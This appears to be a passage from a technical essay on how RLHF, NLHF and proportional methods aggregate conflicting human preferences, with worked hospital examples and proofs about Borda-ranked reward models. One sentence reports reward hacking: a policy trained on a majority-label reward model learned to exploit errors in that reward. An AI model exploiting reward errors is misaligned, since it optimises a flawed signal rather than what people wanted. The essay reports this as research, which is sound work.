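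Annotators who compare pairs of responses can manipulate the result even more easily than voters. A patient only has to mark C as better than B whenever the two are paired. The developer can't distinguish this from an honest preference for C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cites recent work showing that conventional preference learning is vulnerable to this kind of misreporting. Hired annotators probably have little stake in the finished system and know little about how others will label, so they have less incentive to misreport than an organisation that supplies labels and cares about the outcome.

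### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One alternative, the maximal lottery, keeps the majority comparisons and uses chance where they conflict. It is a random choice whose expected majority margin against every option is zero or more, where the margin of a over b is P(a,b) − P(b,a). If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so at weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 the hospital always gets A.

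When majority preferences form a three-way cycle, the lottery gives every option a chance. Suppose the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the lawyers sincerely hold their other ranking, C, A, B. A then beats B by a margin of 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Against A, for example, the lottery loses 0.20 × 0.30 when it draws B and gains 0.30 × 0.20 when it draws C, so it breaks even. The Borda scores for A, B and C are 1.05, 1.10 and 0.85, so the Borda count picks B, which has the smallest chance in the lottery.

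One weakness of maximal lotteries is that an option can lose probability when stakeholders rank it higher. Suppose that lawyers with a weight of 0.05 had originally ranked the answers C, B, A. A's margin over B would have been only 0.20, and the lottery would have given A 56%. When those lawyers move A above B, A's probability falls to 50%. The change strengthens A against B, but it also makes B a weaker opponent for C, the option that beats A. Under the Borda count, moving an option up in a ranking never hurts its chance of winning.

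Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to the training of language models. Instead of fitting one reward per response, the developer uses a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Two policies then play a game. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response. Training looks for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

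π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. As Halpern and colleagues explain, for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no other terms in the objective, the solution is the maximal lottery.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training approaches the solution by self-play, in which the policy competes against responses from successive versions of itself. Developers usually also penalise both players for moving away from the starting model, which makes the solution unique but means it is not exactly the maximal lottery.

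Under NLHF, a cohesive majority gets its first choice every time, however narrow the majority. The patients win with 55% of the vote and would also win with 51%. No one gains by burying B, and including C doesn't change the result. Under certain assumptions about noisy labels, NLHF also has a better worst-case welfare guarantee than Borda. But the pharmacists and lawyers get their last choice every time, and it makes no difference how strongly they oppose it or that they agree B is acceptable.

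### Giving each group a share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that both methods can give everything to one side of a nearly even split. With two options and a 50.1% majority, RLHF without a penalty for changing the model and NLHF both produce a policy that always chooses the majority's option. If two voters in a thousand change their minds, the policy can reverse completely.

The paper introduces two axioms to prevent this. Let w_k be the share of the population whose first choice is option k. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to give each option k a probability of at least αw_k, where α is above zero and equals 1 when the shares match exactly. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can raise the probability of its first choice by misreporting. No matter how the group votes, that probability may not exceed γ₁w_k + γ₂, where the two constants sum to 1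 and γ₁ is positive, so only a group that makes up the whole population could secure its favourite with certainty.

Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and uses that voter's first choice, satisfies both axioms perfectly. But it can't be implemented from pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Every pair is tied if half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, and also if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. Yet random dictatorship would never choose B in the first population and would choose it half the time in the second.

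The paper's method therefore estimates the largest first-choice share each option could have, given the data. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to each rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest pairwise preference share. In the hospital example, this bound is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.20 for C. The method divides each bound by their sum, 1.20, which gives A a probability of 45.8%, B 37.5% and C 16.7%. The true first-choice shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, so B gets more than its share, and A and C each get 83% of theirs.

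The patients can no longer gain by demoting B. If half of them did, B's bound would stay at 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.45, cutting A's probability to 38%. The lawyers can still manipulate the result by reporting C, A, B, which lowers B's bound to 0.25 and raises C's probability from 16.7% to 20%. This also raises the probability of A, their last choice, to 55%, so they may not want to do it. The axiom covers only first choices, and its general guarantee is loose, capping a group with 20% of the population at 60%.

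Always electing the Condorcet winner would leave no share for anyone else, so it is incompatible with proportional shares. The developer can move between the two aims by making each option's probability proportional to u × e^(βu) and adjusting β. At β = 0, the shares are proportional, as above. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the option with the highest bound u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

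| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional, β = 0 | 45.8% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Proportional, β = 10 | 76.2% | 22.9% | 0.8% |
| Random dictatorship | 55% | 25% | 20% |

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They sampled 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs and measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the policy's film to one drawn uniformly at random. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and NLHF 77.1%, but both had a proportionality level α of zero, because some films with supporters had no chance of selection. At β = 0, the new method had a win rate of 59.9% and an α of 0.49, so every film got at least about half its proportional share. As β rose, the win rate climbed to 77.8% and α fell to zero.

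The win rate favours RLHF, because a film's chance of beating a uniformly random film is its Borda score and RLHF picks the Borda winner. The manipulation results are more informative. When one group misreported its preferences strategically, its favourite film's probability rose by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under NLHF and 0.0009 under the new method at β = 1.

The gains were less clear for language models. The researchers fine-tuned a model with three billion parameters and compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On an artificial task about favourite colours, the new method at β = 0 raised α from zero to 0.09, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On a set of 52,000 general prompts, where another language model supplied the preferences, α rose from 0.38 to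 0.50 for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed in expertise. These populations were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle real disagreement.

With M options, no algorithm that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. This limit is 10% for 20 films and 2% for 100 responses.

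In the hospital, only the proportional method, of the three, can work from comparisons and sometimes gives the lawyers C. It also gives them A, their last choice, almost half the time, whereas the Borda count always gives them B. If A is worth 0 to the lawyers and C is worth 1, they do better under the proportional method only if B is worth less than about 0.27. A minority gains from proportional shares when it cares far more about its first choice than about anything else. The pharmacists, whose first choice is everyone's compromise, do worse under both alternatives.

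## Why a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks by Borda score

So far, the hospital has chosen among voting rules knowing everyone's full ranking. A developer training a reward model has only pairwise labels and fits scores to them without awarding Borda points. Under ideal conditions, those scores still rank the responses in the same order as Borda scores would.

### The theorem

Halpern and colleagues state the result for one prompt at a time. The developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from the same known distribution, which is the comparison weight w. There are enough labels to know the preference share P(x,y) exactly for every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others. If a finite set of scores r minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, then for any responses x and y

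r(x) > r(y) exactly when Σ_z w(z)P(x,z) > Σ_z w(z)P(y,z)

The two sums are the weighted Borda scores of x and y.

The theorem doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Annotators can disagree to any extent, and their majority preferences can even form a cycle. The least realistic condition is that scores can vary freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result applies to unrestricted reward functions, whereas a real reward model has limited parameters.

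### The proof

The loss adds up the penalties for all possible labels, weighted by how often each label occurs:

L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y w(x) w(y) P(x,y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y))

where σ is the logistic function. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss the same. So we can take a response x and work out what a small increase in r(x) does to its comparisons with another response z.

In a share P(x,z) of these comparisons, x wins, and raising r(x) lowers the penalty at the rate 1 − σ(r(x) − r(z)). In the rest, z wins, and raising r(x) increases the penalty at the rate σ(r(x) − r(z)). The net rate of change is

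[1 − P(x,z)] σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x,z) [1 − σ(r(x) − r(z))] = σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x,z)

This is the share of wins that the fitted model predicts for x against z, minus the actual share. Adding up over every z, with weights w(z), and setting the total to zero gives

Σ_z w(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ_z w(z) P(x,z)

The left-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for x, and the right-hand side is x's Borda score. The best fit therefore correctly predicts every response's average win rate, although it can be wrong about particular pairs.

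It remains to show that a higher win rate means a higher reward. For a response with reward t, the predicted win rate is f(t) = Σ_z w(z) σ(t − r(z)). Every term increases with t, so f does too, and the same f applies to every response. So if x has a higher Borda score than y, it also has a higher reward, which proves the theorem.

The terms cancel because the curve is logistic. With another curve, such as the one based on the normal distribution, errors on some pairs would count more than others, and the order could differ from Borda's.

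A finite best fit doesn't always exist. If every annotator prefers A to everything else, raising A's reward always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which guarantees exactly one best fit. They prove that the rewards still rank the options by Borda score when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

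### From tournaments to reward models

The equation in the middle of the proof comes from a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. It requires ratings that make each player's expected number of wins equal to the number they actually won. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it.

Halpern and colleagues point out that all these authors assumed the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that model, each player has a true strength, which can be estimated by counting wins. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) made the connection to voting in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, and Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to RLHF, where the assumption of a single true strength is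 hardest to defend because the people comparing responses want different things.

### Fitting the hospital's labels

Suppose the patients, pharmacists and lawyers supply 60%, 15% and 25% of the labels on every pair, and each pair comes up equally often. With C's reward set to zero, the best fit again gives A a reward of 0.77 and B 0.70.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Share the fitted model predicts |
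|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 52% |
| A over C | 60% | 68% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |

No set of rewards can match all three shares. Rewards that matched the shares for A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 82% of the time. The best fit spreads the error evenly, so each prediction is off by about eight percentage points. Each option has one prediction that is too high and one that is too low, so the errors cancel. For example, A's predicted shares of 0.52 and 0.68 add up to its Borda score of 1.20.

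The fitted model can also reverse a majority preference. If the label shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, the rewards are 0.63 for A, 0.84 for B and zero for C. The model then predicts that people choose A over B 45% of the time, although 55% of the labels favour A. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited labels.

The next step is to train the chatbot on the rewards. Suppose the weights are again 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, and the untrained chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. The table shows the results of applying the e^(βr) rule for the ideal case at several optimisation strengths, β.

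| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

At β = 10, the chatbot gives A twice as often as B, although the reward model predicts that people are almost evenly split between them. A quarter of the labels come from people who rank C first, but the chatbot gives C in only about one in 3,000 conversations.

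A real chatbot seldom starts with equal probabilities. Suppose it gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, and the developer samples the responses for comparison from the same chatbot. The starting policy then affects the result in two ways. It sets the comparison weights, which changes the rewards to 0.68 for A and 0.78 for B, as a second wording of C did, and it supplies the old probabilities that training adjusts. At β = 10, the trained chatbot gives B 74% of the time and A 26%. Before training it most often sent people to a pharmacist, and now it most often asks what other medicines they take, although nobody's preferences have changed.

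DPO minimises the same kind of loss, so the factors by which it multiplies the responses' probabilities follow the same order as their Borda scores. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, slightly overstates this by describing the factors as proportional to the scores. In the hospital example at β = 1, A's factor is 2.15 times C's, but A's Borda score, counting self-comparisons as ties, is only 1.48 times C's.

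### The weights nobody announced

A group's share of the labels acts as its stakeholder weight, just as its share of the ballots did. An annotator who labels 200 pairs counts four times as much as one who labels 50. If a developer pays by the label and doesn't limit how many each worker can submit, the fastest workers get the most weight.

This is exact only if each group supplies the same share of the labels on every pair. Suppose the hospital collects 100 labels on each of its three pairs. The pharmacists still supply 45 of the 300, but all of theirs compare A with B, and the patients and lawyers supply the rest in their usual proportions. A's share against B then drops from 60% to 39%, and B wins with a score of 1.32 to A's 1.09. The pharmacists supply 15% of the labels overall but 45% of those on the closest contest, which is between the two leading answers. *Aggregation* makes the general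 point that the effective Borda score depends on who annotates which pairs.

How often each response is sampled determines its weight in the comparisons, so a sampling setting can raise C's share of opponents above 40%, the point at which B overtakes A. The textbook chapter gives the example of annotation pipelines that oversample longer or more controversial outputs.

Developers may also choose pairs deliberately instead of drawing both responses independently. If the hospital compared A with C and B with C but never A with B, the best fit would give A a reward of 0.41 and B a reward of 1.10. B would rank above A, although 60% prefer A to B. The fit still matches each answer's win rate, but the theorem doesn't apply because A and B are no longer compared with the same mix of answers.

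Public leaderboards for language models show how large these effects can be. Users vote between responses from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 votes on 55 models to test how changing the set of competitors affects the rankings. For each model, they looked for the competitor whose presence helped it most, added ten copies of that competitor along with copies of its results, and fitted the scores again. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though typical gains were one to seven places.

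They also added up to 10,000 strategic votes, many of them on pairs that didn't include the model they wanted to promote. This moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places. In both cases a model's rank changed partly because its rivals did better or worse against other models, as one would expect from a Borda count. A reward model's training data is harder for outsiders to tamper with, but the developer makes similar choices about which responses compete whenever it samples them.

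### Taking a majority vote first

Many prominent systems don't train on the full shares. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of these systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise, so a 51% majority has the same effect on training as a 99% majority.

If each comparison is labelled with the majority preference, every share is 0 or 1. An option's Borda score is then the number of majority contests it wins, so the reward model ranks by the Copeland rule. With weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, training on all the labels puts B first, but training on majority labels puts A first, since A wins both its contests. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, but blue wins every majority contest.

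Taking a majority vote can change the winner, depending on the size of the panel. Suppose a new panel of randomly drawn annotators votes each time a pair comes up. With three people on a panel, the 55% majority for A over B becomes 57% of the panel decisions, and B's 80% over C becomes 90%. B still wins overall, and at these weights A overtakes B only when panels have at least 19 members. Small panels therefore give a result between Borda and Copeland, and in this example it is much closer to Borda.

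*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects Condorcet winners, provided that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Despite seeming to contradict the Borda theorem, this result is compatible with it if each pair has only one label, because every observed share is then 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote. But the guarantee then concerns a majority of the labels collected, which may not match the majority of people. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a single label will favour B 45% of the time.

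Majority labels can also form a cycle, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can reproduce one. In the hospital's earlier cycle, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each answer wins one majority contest, so all three get the same reward and training doesn't change the chatbot. A reward model trained on the full labels, which contain more information, ranks B first.

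Evidence is mixed on whether full shares or majority labels work better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on each. On a standard test of reward models, majority labels raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% with one dataset and lowered it from 79.4% to 77.7% with another. Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained on the majority-label reward model soon got worse, as judged by a separate reward model, because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward.

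### Hidden context

The annotator's group is one example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the day of the week, a passing error of judgment, and the instructions the annotator was following. They write the value of response a as u(a,z), where z is the hidden context. Pooling the labels averages the comparisons over z, so the theorem applies to every kind of hidden context. If half the labels follow one instruction and half follow another, each instruction has a weight of one half.

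They first tested the theorem on artificial data, with options spread along a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes the value either twice the position or zero. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda score is only 0.5, the same as an option at 0.4. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values.

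Their larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels from Anthropic. Each item is a conversation with two possible final replies. Annotators compared the replies on helpfulness and honesty for half of the items, and on harmlessness for the other half. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could usually infer the standard from the prompt. To hide the standard, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the original standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as the dataset's creators had agreed with their annotators.

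They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe reply. The table shows how often each reward model scored the unsafe reply higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

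| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers unsafe reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both, pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both, pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both, pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both, pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

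The model trained on harmlessness labels was safe but judged helpfulness no better than chance. Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness labels restored most of the helpfulness accuracy, but the resulting model scored the unsafe reply higher in a quarter of the pairs. An unsafe reply does what the user asked, so its gain from the helpfulness labels can outweigh its loss from the harmlessness labels.

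This is good evidence that pooling two standards can weaken a reward model's safety. It is weaker evidence for the Borda rule in particular, since many ways of averaging would produce a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to resolve than it was in the original data, where the prompt revealed which standard applied.

### Learning a distribution instead of a score

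The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a way to detect hidden context. Each response gets a range of possible values instead of a single reward. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread needn't shrink as the data grow, because it represents disagreement between contexts.

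To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they adapted the r² statistic from regression:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

An r² near 1 means that the responses account for most of the variation in value, and a low r² suggests that something hidden does. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled labels. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the pooling, but 0.53 indicates pooled labels in one version and a single standard in the other. A developer could therefore use one version to compare datasets, but couldn't set a general threshold for a worrying r².

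The risk-averse rows rank replies by the first percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. Suppose an unsafe reply has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a safe reply has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first percentile is about −1.3 for the unsafe reply and −0.2 for the safe one, so the safe reply ranks higher. In the categorical version, this ranking reduced the number of pairs in which the model preferred the unsafe reply from 60 to 25, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The standard pooled model preferred the unsafe reply in 47 pairs, and the model trained only on harmlessness did so in 7.

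Ranking by a low percentile also changes the voting rule, because it favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes. If a model learned each hospital group's Borda points perfectly, the first percentile would be 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B would win, even though A has a higher average. This rule suits conflicts over safety, where an objection should often count for more than an endorsement. It is harder to justify for political or religious questions, where a small group could block any answer it disliked.

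### What later work found

Later researchers kept the idea of a distribution but found that comparisons alone are a poor basis for estimating it. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the means, doesn't change any predicted preference. Neither change affects r² or the order of the first percentiles, so this alone isn't serious for the 2023 method. The experimental results are more damaging, because the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated and the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as plain Bradley–Terry, with 73.2% accuracy against 71.7% on one dataset and 78.7% against 79.4% on another.

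Their remedy adds two rough labels to each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. This raised the best accuracies to 82.1% and 83.8%. Choosing responses by a lower percentile then gave better results, which supports the risk-averse idea. But the labels came from other reward models and language models, so some of the gain may reflect information those models already contained.

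A single bell curve also describes two opposing camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that, in data where several people judged the same responses, their disagreement is often clustered or polarised rather than a small scatter around an average. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) simulates four types of annotator. The 2023 method detected that the rewards were uncertain but couldn't recover the four types, while a method that inferred a hidden variable for each annotator from their choices could.

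*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) traces the problem to averaging over hidden context separately for each response, which ignores that the same person labels many pairs. In the hospital example, such a model could learn that opinion on A is divided, but not that everyone who ranks B first ranks A last. A developer would need to know that to find out which group the chatbot is failing.

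## When the reward model cannot represent the vote

The Borda theorem assumes that training can change one response's score without affecting any other. Under that assumption, the fitted rewards always respect unanimity. If every stakeholder prefers a to b, then anyone who ranks b above a third response also ranks a above it, so a does at least as well as b against every other response. Because a also beats b directly, it gets the higher Borda score and so the higher reward.

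A real reward model can't set each score independently, because a single network scores every response to every prompt, and changing its parameters to raise one score changes others too. Shared parameters let the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but they also mean that the best fit can depart from the Borda ranking. It can even put b above a when every stakeholder prefers a.

### One direction for every response

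Most of the theory uses the simplest model with shared parameters:

r(x) = θ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the d-dimensional embedding of response x, and θ contains one weight for each coordinate. Training adjusts only θ. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this corresponds to removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the rest to compute φ(x), and training a new last layer on the preference labels. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* names this setting linear social choice. Each stakeholder j ranks responses by v_j · φ(x), so v_j works like a vector of objective weights, with the embedding's coordinates as the objectives.

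A linear reward ranks responses by how far they lie along one direction, which rules out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because the middle response always comes second.

Suppose the hospital's embedding measures only caution, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. With weights of 0.55 for the patients, 0.25 for the pharmacists and 0.20 for the lawyers, scores not constrained by the embedding put B first. The best linear fit gives A a reward of 0.61, B 0.31 and C zero, so A wins. No set of labels could put B first in this model, because a linear reward always places B midway between A and C.

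### How training reverses a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear reward model can rank response b above response a even when every stakeholder has linear preferences and prefers a to b. This can happen when the model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad class of other convex losses. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes a complete ranking from every stakeholder.

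Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single stakeholder whose direction is v = (ε, 1) and three options, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). Both ε and δ are small positive numbers, and θ must have length 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the stakeholder values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, so the ranking is a, c, b.

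The best fit is θ = (0.998, 0.055), which assigns rewards of 0.998 to a, 0 to b and −0.094 to c. It therefore ranks b above c, although the only stakeholder prefers c to b. The table compares the penalties for this fit with those for the stakeholder's own direction, scaled to length 1.

| Comparison | Distance between options | Penalty, best fit | Penalty, stakeholder's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
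| a over b | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.289 | 0.512 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total | | 1.344 | 1.677 |

When θ has length 1, the difference in reward between two options can't exceed the distance between them. Turning θ from the worst direction for a pair to the best lowers that pair's penalty by exactly this distance. The comparison of c with b can therefore change the total penalty by at most 0.14, while each of the other two can change it by 1 or more. Pointing θ almost straight at a lowers the combined penalty on those two by about 0.40 and raises the penalty on the comparison of c with b by 0.07.

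The limit on θ's length is essential here because, without it, training could push all three penalties towards zero by pointing θ in the stakeholder's direction and continuing to lengthen it.

### Disagreement limits the reward too

With several stakeholders, nobody has to impose that limit. Suppose 60% of the weight prefers a to b and 40% prefers b to a. If a's reward exceeds b's by Δ, the penalty for the pair is

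0.6 ln(1 + e^−Δ) + 0.4 ln(1 + e^Δ)

This loss is lowest at Δ = 0.41 and rises without bound on either side, because a larger lead for either option increases the loss on the labels that favour the other. Each disputed comparison therefore limits how far θ can extend in that comparison's direction. If the disputed directions span the embedding space, they limit θ in every direction.

Suppose the hospital rates each answer for speed and safety, and uses the two ratings as the answer's embedding. Patients have a weight of 0.60 and care only about speed, while pharmacists have a weight of 0.40 and care only about safety. The reward model trains on answers E, F and G, and later has to score a new answer, H.

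| Answer | Speed | Safety | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 1 | −0.27 |
| G | 0 | 2 | −0.54 |
| H (new) | 4 | 1 | −0.27 |

In every pair of the three training answers, the faster one is less safe, so 60% of the labels favour it. The best free scores for E, F and G are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. The safety marks are evenly spaced too, but the speed marks aren't. The linear model can therefore match the best free scores exactly by giving speed a weight of zero and safety a weight of −0.27.

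This reward model ranks the training answers in Borda order and fits the training data as well as any set of scores could. But it has learned to penalise safety and ignore speed. H is both faster and safer than E, so patients and pharmacists would all choose H, yet the model gives it a lower reward than E.

These marks are the same configuration as in the 2024 proof, expressed in different coordinates. The proof puts the unanimous pair into the training data by adding a near-copy of each answer. Suppose the copy of G is slightly faster and slightly safer than G. Each original comparison now appears in four versions, and comparing an answer with its own copy adds almost the same penalty whatever θ is. The weights therefore hardly change, and G's copy ranks below G although every label on that pair favours the copy. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect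 parameter vector, but that the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle in Constitutional AI as a weighted voter. If we replace the patients with a helpfulness principle and the pharmacists with a harmlessness principle, the same numbers result in a reward model that gives a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

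Unanimity matters more in this setting because there are few voters. If each voter independently had an 80% chance of preferring a to b, three voters would all prefer a about half the time, while fifty would do so about once in 70,000 comparisons. The argument assumes that each principle corresponds to a direction in the embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that such directions approximate some high-level concepts well, but they call it a simplification.

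A developer who uses written principles usually knows which principle produced each label, and so could train a separate reward model for each principle and add up the rewards instead of pooling the labels. If every model ranks a above b, so does any sum of their rewards with positive weights. But the developer would then have to put the models' rewards on a common scale, which isn't necessary when pooling comparisons.

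### More flexible reward models

Unanimity can still fail with a richer reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree, even when the voters' preferences are linear. Their example needs only two dimensions and two principles, which carry two thirds and one third of the weight. They prove the same result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided that the parameters stay within a suitable finite bound.

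Both proofs use more responses than the function is flexible enough to fit. The polynomial construction uses 8 responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The neural network construction uses 27 at width two and about 1.5 million at width 100. Smaller examples may exist, but these show that a larger model doesn't remove the problem if the number of responses can grow with it.

### Choosing the comparisons

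The hospital's choice of answers to compare caused the bad fit on E, F and G. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds again, even for answers outside the training data, if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two voters have different directions.

With such symmetrical data, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's direction. If θ ranked a pair against the voters' unanimous preference, some rotation would bring it closer to every voter's direction without changing its length. That would reduce every voter's part of the loss, so θ couldn't have been the best fit.

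By the same symmetry, the θ fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss points exactly along Σ_j λ_j v_j, the average of the voters' directions weighted by their stakeholder weights, with each v_j scaled to length 1. The hospital's reward model would weight speed and safety 3 to 2, matching the 60% and 40% held by the patients and pharmacists. A model fitted this way correctly ranks any pair on which all voters agree.

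The reward still disagrees with the majority on some pairs, since a reward that followed the patients' majority on every pair would ignore safety altogether. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Always following the majority would make the reward jump from one voter's direction to the other's as the weights crossed 50%, and in many applications a compromise seems preferable.

A developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Doing only that for E, F and G changes the weights to about 0.33 for speed and −0.24 for safety. H now ranks above E, but an answer that gained half a mark of speed and a whole mark of safety would still lose reward. The training data contain no pair in which one answer is both faster and safer, and rescaling can't add one. Hollender and Kraiczy show with a counterexample that evenly distributed directions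 without equal lengths aren't enough either.

Covering every direction is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. They suggest looking for neglected directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, but they don't calculate how many a developer would need. Whether coverage is even also depends on the embedding. If the hospital stretched the safety scale, directions that had been evenly spread would bunch together, and spreading them evenly again would change the balance between patients and pharmacists.

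### A rule that guarantees unanimity

A developer could change the rule instead of the data. Training on majority labels isn't enough, because *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair. Such a rule treats a bare majority the same as a unanimous one, so when it can't satisfy every majority, it may violate a unanimous preference instead of a narrow majority's.

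The paper's alternative is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It starts from each response's Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins, and fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the highest-scoring response among those that some θ can put first while ranking every unanimous pair correctly. The rule then keeps that choice fixed, fills second place in the same way, and continues to the bottom.

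This rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so, and it always ranks a majority's first choice first. Moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. The developer needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, and can estimate both from samples without collecting complete rankings.

The rule solves a linear program each time it tests whether a response fits in a given place. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of responses, so ranking 2,000 responses could take about two million linear programs. Nasipuri and colleagues also point out that the rule returns nothing if no θ ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly. The 2024 paper excludes this case by assuming that some θ reproduces each stakeholder's ranking.

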